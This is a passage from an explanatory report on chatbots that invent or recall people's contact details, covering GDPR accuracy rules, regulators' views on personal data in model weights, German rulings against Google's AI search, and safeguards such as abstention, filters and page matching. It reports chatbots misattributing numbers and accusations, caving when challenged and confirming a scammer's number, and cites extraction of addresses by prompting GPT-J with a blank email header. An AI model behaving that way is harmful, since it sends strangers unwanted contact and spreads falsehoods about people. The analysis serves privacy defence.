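Their paper also contains the main counterargument, which is that a model may change how people use data even if the data is already public. For example, it may spread something further than its owner expected when sharing it. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum developed this idea into a theory called contextual integrity, which holds that people share information with expectations that depend on the setting. A choir might list a member's phone number on a public web page so that other singers can arrange lifts. A chatbot that gives the number to a stranger breaks the expectation,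 even though anyone could have read the page.

Public information can also stop being public. In *Stellungnahme zur Konsultation der BfDI zum datenschutzkonformen Umgang mit personenbezogenen Daten*, a submission to Germany's federal data protection commissioner, law professor Pesch (2025) warns that models can undermine the right to be forgotten. A website may delete somebody's details, or a search engine may stop listing them, but a model trained earlier can still produce them. The attacker can then no longer find the page that Huang and colleagues' argument depends on.

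The argument that contact details were already available is convincing for a predictable work address at a firm that wants to receive mail. It is weaker for a private number on an obscure page, because the difficulty of finding it gave the owner some protection. It fails altogether when a model presents a person's number as belonging to another person or company. Gray had published his own number, but nobody had listed it as a train company's helpline.

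### Whether a guess is personal data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". The definition doesn't require the information to be true, secret or copied from a record. Requiring truth would make little sense, because the regulation also gives people a right to have inaccurate data about them corrected.

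If a chatbot gives Tilda Marrowick's address as tilda.marrowick@example.com, that is information about her, whether the model recalled the address or built it. If the address is wrong, the information is inaccurate. If the chatbot gives tmarrowick@example.com instead, the reply is inaccurate about Tilda and also contains an address that identifies Theo.

The engineer's case is harder, because the replies gave his number as a pharmacy's and didn't mention him. HmbBfDI's *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), a discussion paper by the data protection authority of the German state of Hamburg, explains that a library card showing only digits can be personal data if somebody can link the digits to the cardholder by lawful means and without disproportionate effort. A mobile number should meet that test easily, since anyone can ring it and ask who is speaking. The replies probably concern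 the engineer as well as the pharmacy, because they lead customers to contact him, though a company might object that they contain information only about the pharmacy.

The GDPR doesn't protect companies, so if a chatbot invents a phone number for a pharmacy and the number reaches nobody, the pharmacy has no remedy under the regulation, even if it loses customers.

Under the accuracy principle in Article 5(1)(d) of the regulation, whoever is responsible for processing personal data must keep it accurate and take every reasonable step to erase or correct data that is inaccurate for its purpose. Pesch argues that false statements about people in a model's output conflict with this principle. The guess about Marrowick fits her further point that a model can produce such statements about people who never appeared in its training data, because a user's prompt can supply the name.

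A developer might answer that its chatbot only predicts text, and that it warns users about mistakes. The reference to purpose gives this argument some force, since nobody expects a chatbot's short story to be accurate. But a user who asks for a phone number intends to call it, and the developer can take at least one reasonable step, which is to have the chatbot withhold a number it can't support.

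The Austrian privacy group noyb has cited the accuracy principle in complaints against OpenAI. Its complaint to the Austrian authority in April 2024 concerned a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it couldn't correct the date and could block it only by blocking everything else about the person. In March 2025 noyb complained to the Norwegian authority about a man whom ChatGPT had falsely described as a convicted child murderer, in a story that included true details about his family. These complaints present noyb's reading of the law, not a regulator's decision. A made-up phone number raises the same difficulty as the date of birth, because the developer has no stored entry to correct.

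The GDPR applies to personal details even if they are already public. Its definition of personal data has no exception for public information, and Article 14 expressly covers data that a company has collected from publicly accessible sources. News coverage sometimes suggests otherwise, perhaps because California's consumer privacy law does exclude much publicly available information.

Whether a detail was public does affect whether a company may use it. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy regulators, addressed this in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (December 2024). The opinion describes a three-step test for developers who rely on "legitimate interests" instead of people's consent. They must have a lawful, specific and real interest, the processing must be necessary for it, and the interests and rights of the people concerned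 must not outweigh it. Public availability is one factor in what those people could reasonably expect. Others include the privacy settings of the site the data came from and whether people know their data is online at all.

Guessed contact details seem hard to justify under the second step of the test, which is whether a less intrusive method would do. A developer has a legitimate interest in helping a customer reach a pharmacy, but reading the number off the pharmacy's own website would serve the customer better and wouldn't involve a stranger.

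### Whether the model itself contains personal data

A separate dispute is whether a model's weights contain personal data. In its paper, HmbBfDI argues that a language model stores none. It gives the example of a model that splits the name Mia Müller into the fragments "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and learns in training how often such fragments occur together. HmbBfDI regards these relationships as facts about language, with no information about any particular Mia Müller. It also notes that output may match the training data by coincidence.

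The paper acknowledges that researchers have extracted personal details from models. It argues that such attacks are too laborious to count, because they take technical expertise and nobody can confirm the result without the original training data.

The EDPB set a stricter standard a few months later. A developer can call a model anonymous only if there is an "insignificant" likelihood that somebody could extract personal data about the people whose data was used in training, including by probabilistic extraction, or that a user could obtain such data through queries, intentionally or not. The EDPB leaves regulators to assess each model separately.

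Evidence from open models favours the EDPB's approach. Makhlouf and colleagues got hundreds of verified addresses per run by prompting GPT-J with a blank email header, which takes hardly any expertise. They needed the training data to prove where the addresses came from, but a user who wants to contact someone doesn't need that proof. The argument about fragments isn't persuasive either, because a model that correctly completes a random identifier from the text before it has kept information about one person, in whatever form.

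The point about coincidence is sound, however. The EDPB's test concerns people whose data a developer used in training. If a model constructs tilda.marrowick without having seen any data about her, the guess is not evidence that the model contains her personal data. If it produces heron62, the model probably does contain her data. The difference between completion and recall can therefore determine the legal requirements for the model, but it makes almost no difference to those for the output.

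The two authorities largely agree about chatbots' output. HmbBfDI accepts that replies must comply with the GDPR and that people's rights to access, erasure and correction apply to them. The disagreement matters more for someone who wants a detail removed from a model's weights, or who has a complaint against a company that only keeps a copy of a model.

Hamburg may no longer hold its original position. According to Pesch, two independent sources reported that its representatives expressly gave it up in 2025, at a hearing before the Higher Regional Court in Cologne about Meta's use of personal data for AI training.

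### German rulings on false AI answers

In 2026, German courts began to decide who is responsible when Google's AI search gives false information about someone. Both of the main cases involved the kind of mix-up that sends callers to the wrong person, though neither concerned a phone number.

On 28 May 2026, a regional court in Munich ruled for two related publishing companies (LG München I, 2026). Users who searched for the main company's online shop together with the German word for a scam got an AI-written overview that began with "yes" and described dubious business practices and subscription traps. The software had mixed in information about other firms, and the overview's first source was a law firm's warning that didn't mention the publishers.

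Google argued that users could see the links and check them. The court replied that the chance to disprove a statement doesn't excuse whoever made it. It treated the overview as Google's own statement because the software had worded and arranged it, and had included claims that none of the linked pages made. Google therefore couldn't rely on the EU Digital Services Act's protection for companies that host or link to other people's content. The court applied German law on personality rights because the GDPR protects only natural persons.

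Two parts of the court's reasoning bear directly on guesses. The court held that Google could have checked the overview against the pages it drew on. It also observed that the publishers might have nobody to hold to account if Google weren't responsible, because no other website had made the false statement. This second argument applies even more strongly to a number generated from a model's weights, since there may be no source page.

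On 24 September 2026 a regional court in Aachen followed the Munich decision in a case about false claims made by Google's AI Mode. Given a doctor's name and the German word for suspension from work, AI Mode attributed another professor's suspension, criminal conviction and employment disputes to the doctor, according to *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026). *Google haftet für KI-Falschaussagen* (Schebitz, 2026) reports that the newspaper articles AI Mode linked to didn't contain the doctor's name.

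The doctor asked Google to remove the text on the day he learned of it, and Google declined. A formal warning from his lawyers also failed, and the court then prohibited three versions of the text. The court found that Google could easily have discovered the error by putting the doctor's objections to its own AI. That check is unreliable because chatbots often back down when a user challenges them, as Meta's assistant did with Barry Smethurst. Searching the linked articles for the doctor's name would have been a better test.

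A Berlin court reached a different result on 1 June 2026 in a trade mark case, in which a perfume maker objected to AI summaries that compared its products with cheaper imitations. Beckmann (2026), in *LG Berlin II*, reports the court's view that Google hadn't used the trade marks itself and had only created the technical conditions for presenting other people's content. SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026) says the Berlin and Munich decisions raise the same question of when a platform must treat AI output as its own statement. The two results can be reconciled, since trade mark law has its own test of use and the Berlin summaries repeated comparisons from other websites, whereas the Munich overview contained claims that its sources didn't.

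The law here is still unsettled. The Aachen court issued its order in urgent proceedings without first hearing Google, which can still challenge it (Fabbretti, 2026, *La IA de Google acusó a un médico de un delito*). Google announced an appeal in the Munich case, but the parties then settled out of court, so no higher court has reviewed the reasoning. American courts may rule differently. In 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI against a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely accused of embezzlement.

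The rulings would also help some victims more than others. The Munich court relied on the overview having named the publishers, and both cases concerned damaging accusations. A reply that gives the engineer's number as a pharmacy's contact doesn't name him or accuse him of anything, so his better claim is probably under the GDPR. Marrowick would have a similar problem with a wrong but harmless email address.

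### Choosing when to answer

Developers can intervene after a model has produced a contact detail and before the user sees it. The main options work against different errors.

| Safeguard | Invented phone number | Email address built from a pattern | Recalled private detail | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstain when repeated answers disagree | Usually stops it | Often misses it | Often misses it | Loses some right answers |
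| Mask everything that looks like a contact detail | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it | Hides shops' real numbers |
| Block details that people report | Seldom helps, since the next number differs | Stops that address after a report | Stops it after a report | Victims must find out and complain |
| Give only details found on the firm's own page | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it | No answer if the firm has no such page |

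Abstention requires a decision about how sure is sure enough. The penalty that Kalai and colleagues proposed for wrong answers can take strangers into account. Let p be the probability that the answer is right, b the benefit of a right answer, and r the probability that a wrong one reaches a stranger. If reaching a stranger has a cost of h and reaching nobody has a cost of c, the chatbot should answer only if

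p × b > (1 − p) × (r × h + (1 − r) × c)

Suppose b and c are both 1, and disturbing a stranger is five times as bad, so h is 5. For a phone number with r at 0.4, a wrong answer does 2.6 units of harm on average, and the chatbot should answer only if it is at least 72 per cent sure. At a small firm, a wrong email address might reach somebody else only one time in 20. That lowers the threshold to about 55 per cent, which is still above the 49 per cent for the guess tilda.marrowick. If users are likely to send health details, h might be 50, which raises the threshold for a phone number to about 95 per cent.

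These costs are matters of judgement, and p is hard to measure. Comparing two answers removed most of GPT-5's errors on factual questions, but it misses wrong guesses when both follow the same address pattern. It also misses a wrong pharmacy number that the model has firmly learned, because the model will repeat it. Abstention doesn't help if a chatbot refuses to supply numbers but confirms the ones users give it, as Meta AI did with the scammer's number that Dave Gaudreau pasted in.

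### Filters

Huang and colleagues suggested in 2022 that companies check a model's output for sensitive information and either mask it or refuse to answer. A separate program can do this, so it works even if the model's training leads it to produce the detail. Deciding what to mask is difficult. Many of the strings that Subramani and colleagues' program flagged as phone numbers were something else, and a filter with similar rules would also hide serial numbers and product codes.

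It is also impossible to tell from a number's format whether it belongs to a shop or a private person. A filter could check the request instead and block only requests for individuals' details. That would not have protected Gray or the engineer, because the users in their cases had asked for businesses.

A list of blocked details is more precise, but it protects only the people on it. It can also reveal which addresses are real if a chatbot visibly masks those and leaves invented ones unmasked. Declining all similar requests in the same words would avoid this.

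Filters are still useful where a developer can't safely change the weights. Pesch suggests them as an adequate remedy in some individual cases, because removing one person's data from a model can expose other people's, as Borkar and colleagues found. But a filter is part of the chatbot around the model, so anyone who downloads an open model can run it without one.

### Quoting an official page

A chatbot can avoid guessing by giving out only contact details that it has just found on the firm's own website. An ordinary program can enforce this rule by converting the phone number in the reply and those on the page to the same format, then letting the reply through only if its number exactly matches one on the page. An agent that sends email needs this check before sending, because a person might not look at the address first.

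Showing a link is not enough. In both German cases, the software linked to real pages that didn't mention the doctor or the publishers. A check would have to confirm that the page lists the number as belonging to the right firm. A directory page may list forty firms and forty numbers, and a check that only looked for the name and number somewhere on the page would accept any pairing of them.

The remaining weakness is that the chosen page may be fake or out of date. A scammer can build a convincing copy of a bank's website, and a firm can forget to update its own site. Requiring an exact match would also have let through Novak's old number, which ChatGPT found in a genuine but outdated document.

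Retrieval makes a chatbot more likely to disclose private individuals' real contact details, which they may not want. A rule that permits only details published for public contact would exclude a data broker's list of home addresses. Under that rule, the chatbot could still answer a question about Marrowick by giving her firm's general enquiries address and explaining that it has found no personal one.

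### Placeholders

If a user wants a sample letter or a test database, the model can use a placeholder such as tilda.marrowick@example.com, and no message sent there will bother anyone. When a user needs a real address, a placeholder is a bad answer unless the chatbot clearly labels it as an example. The Australian fireworks business, for example, would also have missed its deadline with a placeholder.

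The model also has to use domains and phone numbers that are actually reserved. The list of reserved domains is short and fixed, so a program can replace any invented address in a sample text with one from the list. Phone numbers are harder because each country sets its own rules, and a number reserved for fiction in one country may be in service in another.

### Removal requests

Under the GDPR, people can ask a company to correct or erase personal data about them, or object to its use. The company normally has a month to respond. For somebody whose number keeps appearing, the most useful request is usually for the company to block that number in every reply. If the company had corrected only a single answer about a pharmacy, the model could still have given out the engineer's number for the bicycle shop. The company would have to keep a record of the number to block it, but it could store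 the record in scrambled form.

The German cases show how uncertain the process is. The publishers' lawyers first emailed their complaint to an address at Google, which replied that it couldn't handle complaints there and referred them to an online form. Three weeks after the first letter, Google asked for more information. Later overviews improved and included a warning not to confuse the publisher with a dubious firm that had come up in a similar context. In the Aachen case, the doctor got a court order less than four weeks after his discovery, but he needed lawyers to do it.

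Pfitzer advises people to tell the company exactly which statement is false and to save screenshots with the search terms, date and time, because AI answers change from one query to the next. A person who only receives the calls can rarely do either, unless a caller passes on a screenshot, as one did for the engineer. Companies could help by accepting reports that give only the phone number and the dates of the calls, and searching their own records of replies for that number.

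A model can rebuild an address like Marrowick's work address from her name, so blocking the exact string works better than deleting it from the training data. The block works only in the products of the company she has asked to apply it.

Huang and colleagues recommend that people choose addresses without an obvious pattern and publish them as pictures instead of text. Avoiding an obvious pattern still makes sense, although few employees get to choose their work address. Publishing addresses as pictures is no longer good advice, because current chatbots can read text in pictures and customers who use screen readers may not be able to.
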